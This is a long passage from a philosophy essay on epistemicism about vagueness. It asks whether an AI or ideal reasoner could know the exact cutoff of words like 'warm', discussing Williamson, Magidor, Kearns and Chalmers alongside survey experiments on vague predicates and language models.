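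Sennet objects that we can remove the schemer from the story. Suppose that whenever somebody says something that would move the cutoff, somebody else happens to say something that moves it back. Domosławski answers that there are still cases at least as normal in which people have no such habit, or in which their habits keep the cutoff at $40,001. This seems right, but the proposal has other difficulties. Some versions imply that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, which would undermine the epistemicist's explanation of why the borderline between clear and unclear cases is itself unclear. Domosławski prefers to keep safety.

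The last possibility is that "rich" only seems vague in Barney's community. W. D. Hart argued in 1992 that "heap of sand" is not vague, since four grains are the fewest that can form a stable heap, with three at the bottom and one on top. If he is right, everyone who used "heap" as the standard example of a vague word was mistaken. Similarly, Jessica and her neighbours treat "rich" as vague because words that seem vague usually are, and nobody has told them about Barney. If he announced that he was keeping the cutoff at $40,000, they could learn it from him, and "rich" would no longer seem vague. On this view, they are like somebody who has not heard which of two red balls its owner has named "Phil".

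Domosławski does not think the puzzle is devastating for epistemicism, and the second way out seems the best of the four. It gives the same verdict on Jessica as on the AI that tossed a coin, because in both cases the truth could not easily have been different, but the believer's method could easily have led to a different answer. It also covers the person with the 1,003, so epistemicists need something like it anyway. Calling "rich" precise has the odd result that a word could stop being vague because of what one person was secretly doing, although nobody else hesitated any less. Williamson disregards knowers outside the speech community on the grounds that vagueness has to do with how a word's speakers use it, and this seems to count against calling "rich" precise too.

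Nobody in this debate denies that Barney knows the cutoff. Domosławski says that "rich" is clearly not plastic for Barney, because its meaning could not easily change without his knowledge. But Sennet stipulates that Barney knows the rule, so the puzzle shows what would follow if there were such a speaker and gives no reason to think there could be one.

An AI that spoke to a large part of a community every day might do some of what Barney does, whether or not anyone wanted it to. Its use of "warm" would be part of the pattern of use that fixed the word's meaning. If it always applied the word from 20.4 degrees upwards, it might help to maintain the cutoff it claimed to have found there.

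### Beliefs that are wired in

Barney and the AI that knows the rule work out the cutoff, but Williamson allows that a creature might know it without working it out. He raises this possibility in reply to Yli-Vakkuri's objection to the claim that plasticity explains all borderline ignorance. The objection uses the sentence "If people use 'warm' in exactly this way, then 20.5 degrees is warm". Nobody knows this sentence to be true, although it could not easily have expressed a falsehood.

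Yli-Vakkuri uses the example to refute the principle that whenever a sentence is true and borderline, there is a close possible case in which it expresses something false. He concludes that epistemicists may have to explain our ignorance in another way. They could say that we cannot tell which rule determines a word's meaning from its use, rather than that "warm" could easily have had a different meaning. For all we know, the actual pattern of use gives "warm" a cutoff of 20.3, 20.4 or 20.5, though only one of these is really possible, since the rule could not have been different. Yli-Vakkuri admits that he has no explanation of why we would be ignorant of the rule.

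Williamson gives up the principle, but thinks that plasticity can still indirectly provide most of the explanation. The record of use is precise, so the first half of the conditional is not borderline. By the standard logic of "definitely", the whole conditional is then borderline exactly when its second half is. So if plasticity explains why "20.5 degrees is warm" is borderline, it also explains why the conditional is. According to Williamson, nobody knows the conditional because a person who accepted it would have accepted a similar but false conditional if use had been slightly different.

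But this answer depends on what the believer is like. Williamson imagines creatures who are "hard-wired" to believe the true conditional and who would not believe a similar one in any close case. In terms of the seven cases, such a creature has the right belief about the actual pattern of use and no belief about the other six, so it never makes a mistake. It differs both from the person who says 20.4 every time and from the AI that gets the answer right every time.

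Williamson thinks that, if we fill in the story suitably, beliefs like these "may bizarrely constitute knowledge". If the creatures also knew that the record of use was correct, they could infer that 20.5 degrees is warm. It would presumably not be a borderline case for them. It would still be one for us, he says, because we use the word differently, even if it happens to mean the same. A correct record of their use does not describe ours. If we met them, we might not be able to tell whether their "warm" meant the same as ours.

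This is the closest Williamson comes to describing someone who knows a cutoff, and he offers it only as a possibility. The story would need some reason why the creatures could not easily have been wired differently. The cutoff is 20.4, so a conditional with 20.3 in place of 20.5 would be false. If a small accident at birth would have given them that conditional instead, their belief would be no better than the coin toss.

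The same safety condition would apply to an AI whose training had left it with a firm verdict on every temperature. If slightly different training texts, or a different random starting point, would have led it to put the cutoff at 20.5, then its belief that the cutoff is 20.4 is unsafe even if correct. If every similar training run would have produced the same correct figure, the condition gives no reason to deny that the AI knows it, even though neither the AI nor its makers could explain why the figure was right. Many people would say that the AI still lacks something needed for knowledge. Williamson can agree, since safety is only a necessary condition, and Domosławski observes that a belief can be safe without being knowledge.

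Williamson's explanation of why the case remains borderline for us does not apply to every AI. His creatures seem to form their own community. An AI that learned "warm" from us and uses it in conversation with us is a member of our community, as Barney is of Jessica's, so the record of its use is also a record of ours. If it knew the cutoff and we still did not, the better explanation would be that it had a method we lacked, since we could not appeal to a slight difference between its word and ours.

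### Whether knowledge needs metalinguistic safety

The argument so far has assumed that knowledge requires metalinguistic safety, so that one can know something only if the sentence one accepts could not easily have expressed something false. Magidor and Kearns argue that knowledge does not require this. Their main argument is a series of cases in which someone's belief lacks metalinguistic safety but is still knowledge. They also argue that even if knowledge did require it, it would not follow that nobody can know where cutoffs lie. The AI that knows the rule illustrates how that could be, since it meets the requirement in all seven cases.

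A belief can seem to be knowledge even though it lacks metalinguistic safety. Suppose an international committee met yesterday and narrowly rejected a proposal to move the zero of the Celsius scale, so that what is now 21.0 degrees would have become 20.5. An office worker who has not heard about the meeting reads 21.0 on a good thermometer and says, "The office is at least 21 degrees." Had the proposal passed, the thermometer would still have read 21.0 and the worker would have said the same words, but they would have been false. So the worker's belief lacks metalinguistic safety. Yet it would be odd to say that the failed vote stops the worker from knowing how warm the office is.

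A defender of Williamson could reply that the worker would have meant the old scale by "degrees" whatever the committee had decided. That is possible, though we usually take the meaning of a unit to depend on the public standard, not on what each user last heard about it. The defender might also say that the vote was not a close possibility, but we can make it as close as we like by changing the example.

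If examples like this are sound, the fact that people could easily have used "warm" differently does not by itself stop the office workers from knowing the cutoff. But a worker who guesses 20.4 could as easily have guessed 20.5 without any change in the word's meaning, and this is enough to make the guess unsafe. Most of our ignorance would therefore remain, explained by unreliable methods rather than plasticity.

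The exception is a person whose guess is not fickle, such as someone brought up on the figure 20.4 who would never have settled on any other. If the cutoff is in fact 20.4, this person's belief could not have been false, and nothing in their character makes it likely that they would have believed anything else. The only obvious fault in the belief is that it lacks metalinguistic safety, because if use had been slightly different, the person would have gone on saying 20.4 when the word's cutoff was somewhere else. Someone who thinks that knowledge does not require metalinguistic safety needs another reason to deny that the stubborn person knows the cutoff. The best candidate is a lack of evidence. The worker in the Celsius example has a thermometer reading, which bears directly on how warm the office is, but the stubborn person has nothing that bears on whether the cutoff is 20.4 rather than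 20.5. This explanation is plausible, but it moves away from the idea that safety can account for the ignorance.

Another argument is that the stubborn person fails an ordinary safety test. Everyone knows that "warm" applies to an office just when the office is warm. So if the stubborn person knew that an office at 20.4 degrees is warm, they could infer that "warm" applies to it. But the word applies to that office because of how people use it, and a few speakers with slightly different habits could easily have changed that. The stubborn person would still have believed that the word applied. So their belief about the word is unsafe in the same way as a belief about the number of leaves on a tree, and showing this requires no special principle about sentences. If they cannot know the conclusion of so simple an inference, perhaps they did not know the premise.

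This argument applies equally to the Celsius example. The worker who knows that the office is at least 21 degrees can infer that the phrase "at least 21 degrees" applies to it, and yesterday's vote could easily have made that false. If we still want to say the worker knows what the phrase applies to, safety is too strict about facts that somebody nearly changed without our knowing, and it cannot be used against the stubborn person either.

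Magidor separates claims about words from claims about things in another way. Some statement of the form "'tall' refers to being over n metres in height" is true, but nobody knows which one. Williamson holds that the true one is borderline, because the word "refers" is itself plastic. Magidor argues that it is not borderline, although the matching statement that someone is tall just in case they are over n metres in height is. On this view, we do not know the statement about reference because we lack the means to discover a precise fact about our use of words, as we lack the means to count the leaves on a distant tree, and vagueness is not the reason. From this fact and the trivial principle that people are tall if "tall" applies to them, we can deduce the borderline statement. Most theorists of vagueness reject the idea that definite premises can have a borderline conclusion. But Magidor's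 view suggests that a superhuman knower could first find out what the word refers to, as an ordinary fact about a population of speakers, and then use the word to state what it had learned.

Epistemicists might take this further and say that the ignorance involved in vagueness is ignorance about sentences. On this proposal, the office workers don't know whether the sentence "20.5 degrees is warm", as they use it, is true. The sentence could easily have been false, so ordinary safety explains their ignorance, and epistemicists no longer need metalinguistic safety. But this changes the subject, because a worker at 20.5 degrees is wondering about the office, not about English. A Polish colleague who wonders whether the office is "ciepłe" seems to be wondering about much the same thing. The proposal also allows that the worker knows the office is warm and is unsure only whether the sentence for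 saying so is true, which hardly anyone would believe of a person in a borderline case.

If knowledge does not need metalinguistic safety, little changes in practice for people. They still lack a reliable way of finding the cutoff, because they know neither the whole pattern of use nor the rule. The difference matters more for an AI, which on Williamson's requirement has to keep up with use. An AI that surveyed all use a year ago, applied the right rule and has not looked since would no longer know that 20.4 degrees is warm, because the word could easily have shifted in the meantime. If Magidor and Kearns are right, the AI might still know this, provided the word had not in fact shifted. It would need to know the rule and survey use thoroughly once, but not follow every change.

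## Whether more data on usage would reveal the cutoff

An AI that follows every change in how people use "warm" can find the cutoff only if it also knows the rule by which use determines meaning. Williamson thinks it could not learn this rule just by collecting more data on use. He writes in *Vagueness* (p. 232) that someone who knew all the details of the pattern of use would "still be ignorant of the manner in which they determined" a word's meaning.

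He rejects both majority and unanimous assent as the rule (p. 206), and thinks perhaps nobody can offer more than "a few vague salutary remarks" about the connection (p. 209). He does not think this counts against epistemicism, because its rivals have no recipe either.

Comparing epistemicism with rival theories helps Williamson less than it seems to. Every theory of language has to explain how use gives "warm" a meaning, but only a theory with cutoffs has to explain how use sets the cutoff at 20.4 degrees rather than 20.5. Williamson assumes that meaning cannot differ without some difference in use, but that assumption does not explain why the cutoff falls where it does. As Rosanna Keefe objected in 2000, identical exam scripts should get the same mark, but nobody can work out the pass mark from that principle.

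### What a survey could settle

Suppose a survey of office workers gives the following invented figures, which replace the even spread of the earlier examples. People call an office warm 10% of the time at 19.0 degrees, 30% at 19.9, 50% at 20.6, 70% at 21.1 and 90% at 21.8, and otherwise say it is not warm. The cutoff then depends on the rule that derives it from usage.

| Rule | Cutoff | Office at 10.0 | Office at 20.5 | Office at 21.0 | Office at 24.0 |
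|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Warm" applies unless more than 90% deny it | 19.0 | not warm | warm | warm | warm |
| At least half of well-informed judgments | 20.4 | not warm | warm | warm | warm |
| At least half of all judgments | 20.6 | not warm | not warm | warm | warm |
| At least 90% of all judgments | 21.8 | not warm | not warm | not warm | warm |

The rule at the top resembles Watson's default of truth, and the rule at the bottom is closer to Williamson's default of falsity. All four rules agree about every clear case, including the offices at 10.0 and 24.0 degrees.

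A bigger survey would measure the percentages more precisely. With 100 judgments at each temperature, the standard error of a percentage near 50%, its typical chance error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or 5 points. With a million judgments it is 0.05 points. Near 20.6 degrees the percentage rises by roughly 30 to 40 points per degree, so the small survey would locate the temperature at which half of people say "warm" to within one or two tenths of a degree, and the large one to within about two thousandths. But even a billion judgments would not narrow the 2.8-degree spread of the cutoffs in the table, because the cutoffs come from different rules, and people who favour different rules can agree completely about what speakers say.

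Usage data can be evidence against some rules for where the cutoff lies. Suppose that "warm" applied only where everyone would use it, and that one person in 10,000 would not call an office warm even at 24 degrees. A survey of 100 people would probably find no dissenters at that temperature, while a survey of a million would find about 100. The more people we asked, the higher the cutoff would go, until no ordinary office counted as warm. So Williamson is right to reject the unanimity rule, and his reason does not depend on epistemicism.

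The percentages would reveal the cutoff only if we knew how far, and in which direction, people tend to err. If they are as likely to err in one direction as in the other, half of them will say "warm" at the cutoff, which must therefore be 20.6. But the percentage at every temperature would be the same if the cutoff were 20.4 and people were on average 0.2 degrees too cautious, or if it were 21.8 and they were 1.2 degrees too generous. No survey of this kind can therefore favour one of these hypotheses over the others. Nor could the survey show that there is a cutoff at all. If Dorr is right that someone who knew all the relevant facts would still not want to answer yes or no in a borderline case, the percentages could rise in the same way.

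Researchers would also have to decide whom to ask. People in Helsinki and Mumbai may well differ about which offices are warm, so the temperature at which a majority starts to call an office warm depends on how many of each the researchers include. Williamson concedes that the notion of a speech community is vague, and he does not rule out a community of one. An AI with a record of everything anyone has ever said would still need to know which parts of the record were relevant to what the designer's word means.

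### Correcting people's mistakes

Some judgments in such a survey will be mistaken, and Williamson doubts that we can tell which ones (p. 207).

An AI could identify some mistaken judgments about whether an office is warm without knowing where the cutoff is, because a thermometer shows who has misjudged the temperature. About 44 people in 100 would call an office at 20.4 degrees warm, if the percentage rises steadily between the surveyed temperatures. Suppose that 12 of the other 56 are sitting in a draught and think the office is colder than it is. Without them, 44 of the remaining 88 say "warm", which is exactly half, so a majority rule for well-informed judgments puts the cutoff at 20.4. The AI could also identify people with false beliefs about how warm most offices are without knowing the cutoff.

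Instead of leaving out the 12 people in the draught, we could count what they would have said if they had known the temperature. If all of them would have said "warm", and there are 12 such people in every 100 at nearby temperatures too, the cutoff falls to about 20.2. It is hard to see what observation could show which method is right.

Mistakes are harder to identify when everyone has read the thermometer and knows what offices are usually like. Some people will still call 20.5 degrees warm and others will not. According to epistemicists, one group is mistaken. But to find out which, we would already have to know the cutoff, and that is what we wanted to learn from the survey.

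Kerr and Scharp think mistakes do not affect what a word means, because someone who mistakes a window for a door still accepts all the same inferences about windows and doors.

This is a good answer for windows, but the inferences that people accept about warmth do not determine its cutoff. If the cutoff depends partly on how people classify offices, their mistakes about which offices are warm matter again, because those mistakes are part of the classification.

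Testing rules on words with known boundaries could eliminate some of them, but it would not show which of the rest to apply to "warm". Many people, asked quickly whether 91 is a prime number, would say yes, although it is 7 times 13. If most people said so, a simple majority rule would imply that "prime" applies to 91, which is false. This supports Williamson's claim that the majority line is not the line between truth and falsity, and it supports counting only well-informed judgments. But it does not help us choose between requiring half and requiring 90% of those judgments. Everyone who does the division agrees that 91 is not prime, so both rules give the right answer. Words on which well-informed people divide evenly are vague, so we have no known boundary to test the rules against.

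### Whether linguists already know the rule

Kerr and Scharp reply more directly to the claim that nobody knows the rule. Linguists build theories that assign meanings to words and sentences, and they broadly agree on what counts as evidence for such theories. Kerr and Scharp argue that the theories and the evidence together show how meaning depends on use. On their view, we already know the rule imperfectly, even if we had not realised it, and nothing obvious stops us from improving that knowledge.

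Their main example comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. If Jones buttered the bread in the kitchen at midnight, it follows that he buttered the bread in the kitchen. A theory cannot explain this inference if it treats the longer sentence as a relation between four things (Jones, the bread, the kitchen and midnight) and the shorter one as a relation between three. Davidson proposed that both sentences describe an event, and that the longer one adds when it happened. Speakers' judgments about which sentences follow from which gave linguists a reason to prefer Davidson's theory.

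A theory of "warm" can succeed in the same way. On a common approach, an office counts as warm if its temperature reaches a standard that the context supplies. This explains why any office warmer than a warm one is warm, and why a greenhouse and an office can need different temperatures to count as warm. But the theory works equally well with a standard of 20.4 or 20.6 degrees, so the linguist who proposes it does not have to choose. Kerr and Scharp consider a similar objection, that knowing the logical form of a sentence is not the same as knowing where a word's boundary lies. They answer that semantic theories, including Davidson's, do assign words determinate extensions, the sets of things they apply to. That is true, but a theory can imply that "warm" has some exact extension without implying which one.

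An example of Williamson's, which Kerr and Scharp quote in reply to a different objection, illustrates what is missing. Someone knows that Constantinople fell in the fifteenth century but not in which year. They know that 1453 was before 1460, and Constantinople fell in 1453, but they do not know that it fell before 1460. Similarly, an AI might know everything about the temperatures from 20.4 upwards, including that 20.5 is one of them, without knowing that "warm" stands for those temperatures. Kerr and Scharp point out that if a theory specifies which set of things "lavender" stands for, we can work out whether a particular wall is lavender. But it is difficult to get such a theory.

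Kerr and Scharp see no reason why a program could not construct semantic theories from linguistic data, just as programs have already made discoveries from other kinds of data. Some have worked out general equations of motion from records of objects' positions and velocities. Another predicted, from patterns in the wording of published papers, that a certain compound would be thermoelectric, meaning that it could turn heat into electricity.

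It very likely could, but scientists could check these successes. A wrong equation of motion will eventually give the wrong position for some object, and a laboratory can test a compound. A semantic theory also predicts something, namely what people will say, but a theory with a cutoff of 20.4 and slightly cautious speakers makes the same predictions as one with a cutoff of 20.6 and unbiased speakers. A program that constructs theories from data would have no more reason than we do to prefer one of them.

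### No algorithm, and possible chaos

Williamson's remark that there is no algorithm from use to meaning could mean, in a strict mathematical sense, that no computer program gives the right answer for every possible pattern of use. Even if this is true, it would not rule out an AI finding the cutoff for "warm". Only a problem that includes infinitely many questions can be unsolvable by any program, and the designer is asking about one word in one community. Whatever the cutoff is, some program prints it. The AI's difficulty is knowing which program prints the right number.

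Williamson's suggestion that meaning may depend chaotically on use raises a different difficulty. In a chaotic process, tiny differences at the start become large differences later, even when the process follows a very simple rule. One such rule multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself, multiplies the result by four, and repeats. A small error in the starting number doubles, on average, at every step, so after about 30 steps an error of one part in a billion makes the answer useless. If use determined meaning in anything like this way, an AI could know the rule and still not find the cutoff, because its estimate of use would never be accurate enough.

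An epistemicist who accepts Williamson's account of knowledge has to hold that meaning depends chaotically on use only within the borderline zone. Suppose a slight change in how people talk could have moved the cutoff for "warm" to 9 degrees. Then "An office at 10 degrees is not warm" could easily have expressed something false, and on Williamson's account we would not know that an office at 10 degrees is not warm. But we do know that. This limit also answers the worry that nobody could learn a word whose meaning depended chaotically on its use, because learners need only pick up the clear cases, which small changes in use don't affect.

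Within the borderline zone, chaos would prevent an AI that estimated use from a sample, however large, from finding the cutoff. An AI with an exact record would do better, because it could count exactly how many times people have called an office at 20.4 degrees warm. But if meaning also depends on what people are disposed to say, those dispositions may not be exact enough to count. So chaos would be a serious obstacle to any AI we could build, though not necessarily to an omniscient being.

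### What might choose between the rules

Scientists often have to choose between theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The majority rule is arguably the simplest here, because it treats "warm" and "not warm" alike. If each required 90% agreement, "warm" would begin at 21.8 degrees, "not warm" would apply at 19.0 and below, and an office at 20 degrees would be neither, which epistemicists cannot accept. To use any threshold other than half, they have to favour one side, as Williamson does when he makes falsity the default. Simplicity therefore seems to support the majority rule, which Williamson rejects.

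It is unclear how much simplicity should count. In physics, simple theories have often predicted new cases correctly, which is a reason to prefer them. We have no such record for rules that determine a word's meaning from its use, because nobody has found the cutoff of a vague word and compared it with the one the simplest rule implied.

According to interpretationism, which Williams (2005) develops in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, the best semantic theory determines what words mean. If being the best theory is partly a matter of being simple, then simplicity helps determine the right cutoff as well as being evidence for it. An AI that could identify the best theory would then know where "warm" stops applying. But it would have to know how to balance simplicity against agreement with what people say, and a small change in the balance could move the cutoff from 20.6 to 20.4. If nothing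 settles the exact balance, then on this view nothing settles the exact cutoff either, and the epistemicist is wrong.

David Lewis proposed that some possible meanings are more natural than others because they correspond better to real divisions in the world. This plausibly explains why "orchid" picks out a group of related plants and not that group plus a few similar-looking lilies. It helps little with "warm", since the temperatures from 20.4 degrees upwards do not form a more natural group than those from 20.6 upwards. Perhaps physiologists will discover that something in the human body changes abruptly at 20.9 degrees. That would be a reason to put the cutoff there, but we would not put it at 27 degrees if the change occurred there, because nearly everyone already calls the office warm well below that temperature. So an AI would need to know how far a word's meaning can depart from its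 use to fit a natural division, and this is again a question about the rule.

The remaining possibility is that a superhuman reasoner could find the true theory of meaning by thinking, as mathematicians find proofs. If the rule could not have been different, it may be discoverable without experiments, as theorems are. We may have no idea whether a conjecture about numbers is true, but we know what would settle it. Somebody could produce a proof, which other people or a computer program could check line by line even if none of them could have thought of it. Or somebody could find a number for which the conjecture fails.

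Nobody has described anything that would show that the cutoff is 20.4 degrees. Wright thinks epistemicists have to explain both why we cannot locate cutoffs and why we "lack any clear conception" of what locating one would be. If the AI gave us a theory of meaning that implied 20.4, we could check the calculation and the theory's answers about clear cases, but a rival theory that implied 20.6 could pass the same checks.

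An explanation from the AI would not be enough either. Kerr and Scharp use the example of a hospital program that chooses which of two patients to treat to show why trust in an AI depends on explanations. The untreated patient's family will want to know why, not just that the program decided it. For "warm", a good explanation might be that the AI counts only the judgments of people who know the temperature, and draws the line at half of them. The designer would then know which rule the AI had used but could still reasonably ask why it was the right one.

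This does not prove that the AI could not know. A reasoner far better than us might see a decisive reason for one rule, even if we could not follow it. We could then believe the AI because of its record in other fields, as most people believe mathematicians. But nobody has ever been able to check an answer in this field, and if the AI had found the right rule by luck, it would not know the cutoff.

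### Whether meaning depends on use alone

All of this assumes that some rule determines meaning from use, even if nobody knows the rule. Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor deny this in *Semantic Sovereignty* (2012). They argue that two possible worlds could differ in what people's words mean without differing in any other way. If they are right about "warm", people in two worlds could say and do exactly the same things in the same surroundings, even though the cutoff was 20.4 degrees in one and 20.6 in the other. An AI that knew everything about use, and everything else except the facts about meaning, could not tell which world it was in.

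Hattiangadi (2017) gives a more exact statement of the principle that they reject. It says that if we can match the parts of one individual with the parts of another, perhaps in a different possible world, so that everything corresponds in all respects unrelated to meaning, then everything corresponds in meaning too. Hattiangadi argues that this fails if those respects are purely qualitative, like having a certain mass or height, and do not include facts about which particular individual something is.

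Names illustrate this most easily. A universe could have two exactly similar halves, with a mountain in each, and people in it could somehow have named just one of the mountains. A purely qualitative description of that universe would be equally accurate if they had named the other. Dorr raises a similar possibility against epistemicism. Speakers might be related in exactly the same way to two candidates for the mountain they call "Kilimanjaro", although the name refers to only one. The rule that statements are false by default cannot settle which one, because it would make the name refer to neither.

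Dorr's other example is mathematical and comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom. The number i is a square root of −1, but so is −i. If we exchange i and −i everywhere, so that a + bi becomes a − bi, every correct sum and product remains correct. So any equation with real coefficients that is true of i is also true of −i, and nothing in algebra could show which of the two roots mathematicians have been calling "i". If the symbol does refer to one of them, use does not seem to have determined which.

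These examples do not show that "warm" works the same way. They depend on a perfect symmetry between two candidates, and 20.4 and 20.6 degrees are not symmetric, because people say "warm" more often at one than at the other. Someone could accept that use does not determine the meanings of certain names and mathematical symbols, and still hold that it determines the cutoffs of words for temperature. Showing that the cutoff could vary while use stayed the same would require a different kind of example, and some philosophers reject even the existing ones.

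Even if meaning does not supervene on anything else, it might still be reliably linked to use by a law that could have been different, as some philosophers think consciousness is linked to the brain. The AI would then have to discover that law, and reasoning alone would not be enough because the law is contingent. Its evidence would be the meanings we already know, which are the clear cases, and the rules in the table all agree about those.

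### Chalmers's ideal reasoner

The philosopher David Chalmers is more optimistic about what reasoning could do. *Constructing the World* (Chalmers 2012) begins with Laplace's claim that a vast enough intellect would be uncertain of nothing if it knew the laws of nature and the position of everything at one moment. Chalmers thinks something like this is true if the intellect also has other information, such as facts about conscious experience and about its own place in the world. His central thesis, A Priori Scrutability, is that there is a limited class of basic truths from which an ideal reasoner could work out every other truth. More exactly, for any truth, such a reasoner could know without relying on experience that it holds if the basic truths do.

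The reasoner in this thesis works from a complete description of the world without interacting with it, so its inquiry does not change how people use words. An AI that asked a million office workers whether each tenth of a degree was warm might well change how they used "warm". Chalmers, in *Glossary (for Constructing the World)*, calls a sentence semantically fragile if investigating whether it is true changes what it expresses, and "20.5 degrees is warm" could be fragile. The AI could avoid the problem by predicting people's answers without asking them.

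Chalmers's account also offers a reply to Williamson's remark about algorithms. Chalmers holds that understanding a word consists in an ability to apply it when given enough information about a case, and that this ability does not depend on a definition. For example, suppose Smith has good but misleading evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet nearly everyone judges, without needing a definition of knowledge, that it is not knowledge. Philosophers have used such cases to refute one proposed definition after another. If Chalmers is right, an ideal reasoner might be able to see that an office at 20.5 degrees is warm even though there is no formula for "warm".

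However, people who hear about Smith mostly reach the same verdict, while people who learn more about an office at 20.5 degrees go on hesitating. Chalmers also imagines a device, the Cosmoscope, that would convey all the information about the physical world and conscious experience in virtual reality. Someone with a Cosmoscope could plausibly find out whether there was a chair in a certain office, or what its occupants thought of the heating, but it is hard to believe that watching every English speaker who ever lived would show them where "warm" stops applying. Perhaps an ideal reasoner would see something in the scenes that we would miss, but the appeal of the device gives us no reason to think so.

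Chalmers does not claim that it would. According to Turner (2014), in *Scrying an Indeterminate World*, he considers an argument that runs as follows for the office:

1. Either an office at 20.5 degrees is warm or it is not.
2. If it is warm, an ideal reasoner could work out that it is.
3. If it is not warm, an ideal reasoner could work out that it is not.
4. So an ideal reasoner could work out whether it is warm.

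Chalmers finds the conclusion implausible when it is indeterminate whether the office is warm, so he limits his thesis to determinate truths, and steps 2 and 3 no longer follow from it. Turner suggests that this limit is unnecessary. One could keep the conclusion and say that it is indeterminate which of the two things the reasoner could work out, just as it is indeterminate whether the office is warm.

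The natural justification for Chalmers's restriction is that an indeterminate case leaves nothing to know, so an ideal reasoner does not fall short by not knowing it. Turner points out that this works only if a statement cannot be both true and indeterminate. If it could, a reasoner who had worked out that the statement was indeterminate would still have to find out whether it was true. Epistemicists hold that borderline statements are often true. On their view, an office at 20.5 degrees can be a borderline case of "warm" and also be warm. So if epistemicism is correct, the fact that a case is borderline does not justify the ideal reasoner's ignorance. Either the reasoner could find the cutoff, or there are truths that even an ideal reasoner could not work out from the basic ones. Williamson's neutrality about beings with greater powers than ours leaves both possibilities open.

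Turner finds three responses in Chalmers for when a truth seems out of the ideal reasoner's reach. He can insist that the reasoner could work it out, declare the matter indeterminate, or add something to the basic truths, which Turner calls letting the reasoner "peek". Someone persuaded by Kearns and Magidor might have to choose the third and include facts about meaning among the basic truths. But Chalmers requires the basic truths to use only a small stock of concepts, perhaps ten or twenty families of them. This rules out a separate entry for the cutoff of every vague word, but it would allow a general law linking use to meaning, from which the reasoner could calculate that "warm" begins at 20.4 degrees. An AI that had to discover that law for itself would face the same problem as in the office survey, where four rules fit the data.

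## What experiments on people and language models show

Researchers have run real surveys much like the imaginary survey of office workers. Williamson helped run one of them, which was meant to support epistemicism.

### Asking people for the cutoff

Bonini, Osherson and colleagues (1999), in *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates*, gave questionnaires to students at Italian universities. One group wrote down the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is tall. A separate group wrote down the greatest height that makes it false. Other questions were about old people, long films and so on. There was a gap for nearly every word. For "tall", the heights given for "true" were well above those given for "false".

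The researchers then asked the students about quantities with an exact value they did not know, such as the average height of 30-year-old Italians. One group gave the smallest height that counts as at least average, and another gave the greatest height that counts as below average.

| Question | Average lowest "yes" | Average highest "no" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall man | 179.6 cm | 164.1 cm | 15 cm |
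| Man of at least average height | 171.5 cm | 150.5 cm | 21 cm |
| Old person | 76.6 years | 62.3 years | 14 years |
| Person of at least average age | 55.7 years | 35.8 years | 20 years |
| Long film | 165.2 min | 122.0 min | 43 min |
| Film of at least average length | 131.1 min | 83.7 min | 47 min |

Bonini and colleagues explained the gaps by supposing that people would rather withhold a word than apply it wrongly, so someone who does not know where a boundary lies will stay well clear of it on either side. Because the same gaps appeared for "tall" as for average height, they concluded that people mentally represent vague words the same way as words whose sharp boundaries they are uncertain of. They accepted that the gaps also fit theories on which borderline statements are neither true nor false, or true to a degree, but rejected those theories on other grounds.

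Even if this is right, it is a conclusion about psychology. People could treat "tall" as if it had a hidden cutoff when it has none.

It may not be right, because the questionnaire ran two questions together, as Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach (2011) noticed in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*. It asked for the smallest height that makes a man tall, but the line to fill in asked only for a height at or above which a man counts as tall. Someone who thinks tallness begins at 170 cm could truthfully write 180 there, or 500. Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach tested 713 students in Calgary and Toronto. They gave some the original wording and asked others only for the smallest height at which it is still true to call a man tall, or for the matching height for "false".

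With the original wording, the gap for "tall" appeared again, at 182.5 cm against 177.3 cm. With the new wording the order reversed, to 166.9 cm against 173.5 cm, so that on average a man of 170 cm was both tall and not tall. For "old" and "long" the two groups no longer differed significantly. The answers averaging 173.5 cm had a standard deviation of 68 cm, so some of them can't have been anywhere near the height of an adult man. Other students left the question blank or wrote that it was absurd. On Williamson's theory, leaving it blank is the sensible response, because nobody can know the answer.

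The wording of the question about average height is a separate problem. It describes a man of at least average height as "not too tall and not too short", which could lead students to read "average" as another vague word. If they did, it is no surprise that they treated it like "tall".

Serchuk and colleagues argue that nearly every theory of vagueness can explain every possible result, so they do not conclude in favour of any. An epistemicist can attribute a gap between the two groups' answers to caution, an overlap to carelessness, and a close match to both groups guessing near the real cutoff. This seems right, and it means that asking people where the boundary is does not test whether there is one.

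### Fewer "can't tell" answers than one might expect

Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed 76 students a picture of five men in a police line-up and asked them to mark statements about each man as true, false or "can't tell". For the borderline man, who was 5 feet 11 inches, 46.1% of the students marked "he is tall" as true and 44.7% marked it as false. For "he is not tall", 25.0% chose true and 67.1% chose false.

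Of the 76 students, 34 denied that the man was tall and 51 denied that he was not tall, so at least nine must have denied both. According to epistemicism, one of the two statements is true, so these students made a mistake. Alxatib and Pelletier think the students were responding to a gap between truth and falsity. But some students also accepted that the man was "tall and not tall". The simplest gap theories do not predict this, so Alxatib and Pelletier had to add an account of how people interpret such statements in conversation.

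Fewer than one student in ten chose "can't tell" for either statement. If people thought that in a borderline case there is a fact they are missing, "can't tell" would be the natural answer. The result fits Dorr's view that "I don't know" is the wrong thing to say about such cases. An epistemicist can reply that people may be ignorant without realising it, and that "can't tell" may have sounded to the students like giving up.

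In *Vagueness Intuitions and the Mobility of Cognitive Sortals*, Baumgaertner describes an idealised mind whose categories shift as it uses them, and proves that the more flexible a category is, the less precisely one can locate its boundary. If people are like this, they would fail to find a sharp boundary even if they had one, so we should expect scattered answers whether or not cutoffs exist.

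### How well language models predict what people say

Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read, so one might expect them to track the pattern of use better than any speaker. In a case about whether the word "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered a contractor's work, the American federal judge Kevin Newsom suggested that models could help courts learn how people ordinarily use a word, because they are trained on so much ordinary writing.

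Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) call this the "omniscience" argument in *Prompting from the bench*. They tested it on 138 disputes based on real insurance contracts, such as whether a satellite navigation device counts as a car "accessory". An earlier study had collected about 30 people's verdicts on each dispute. Purushothama and colleagues asked 15 models about every dispute in nine wordings that should all get the same verdict. One asked whether the person was covered, another whether the person was not covered, and others changed the order of the options.

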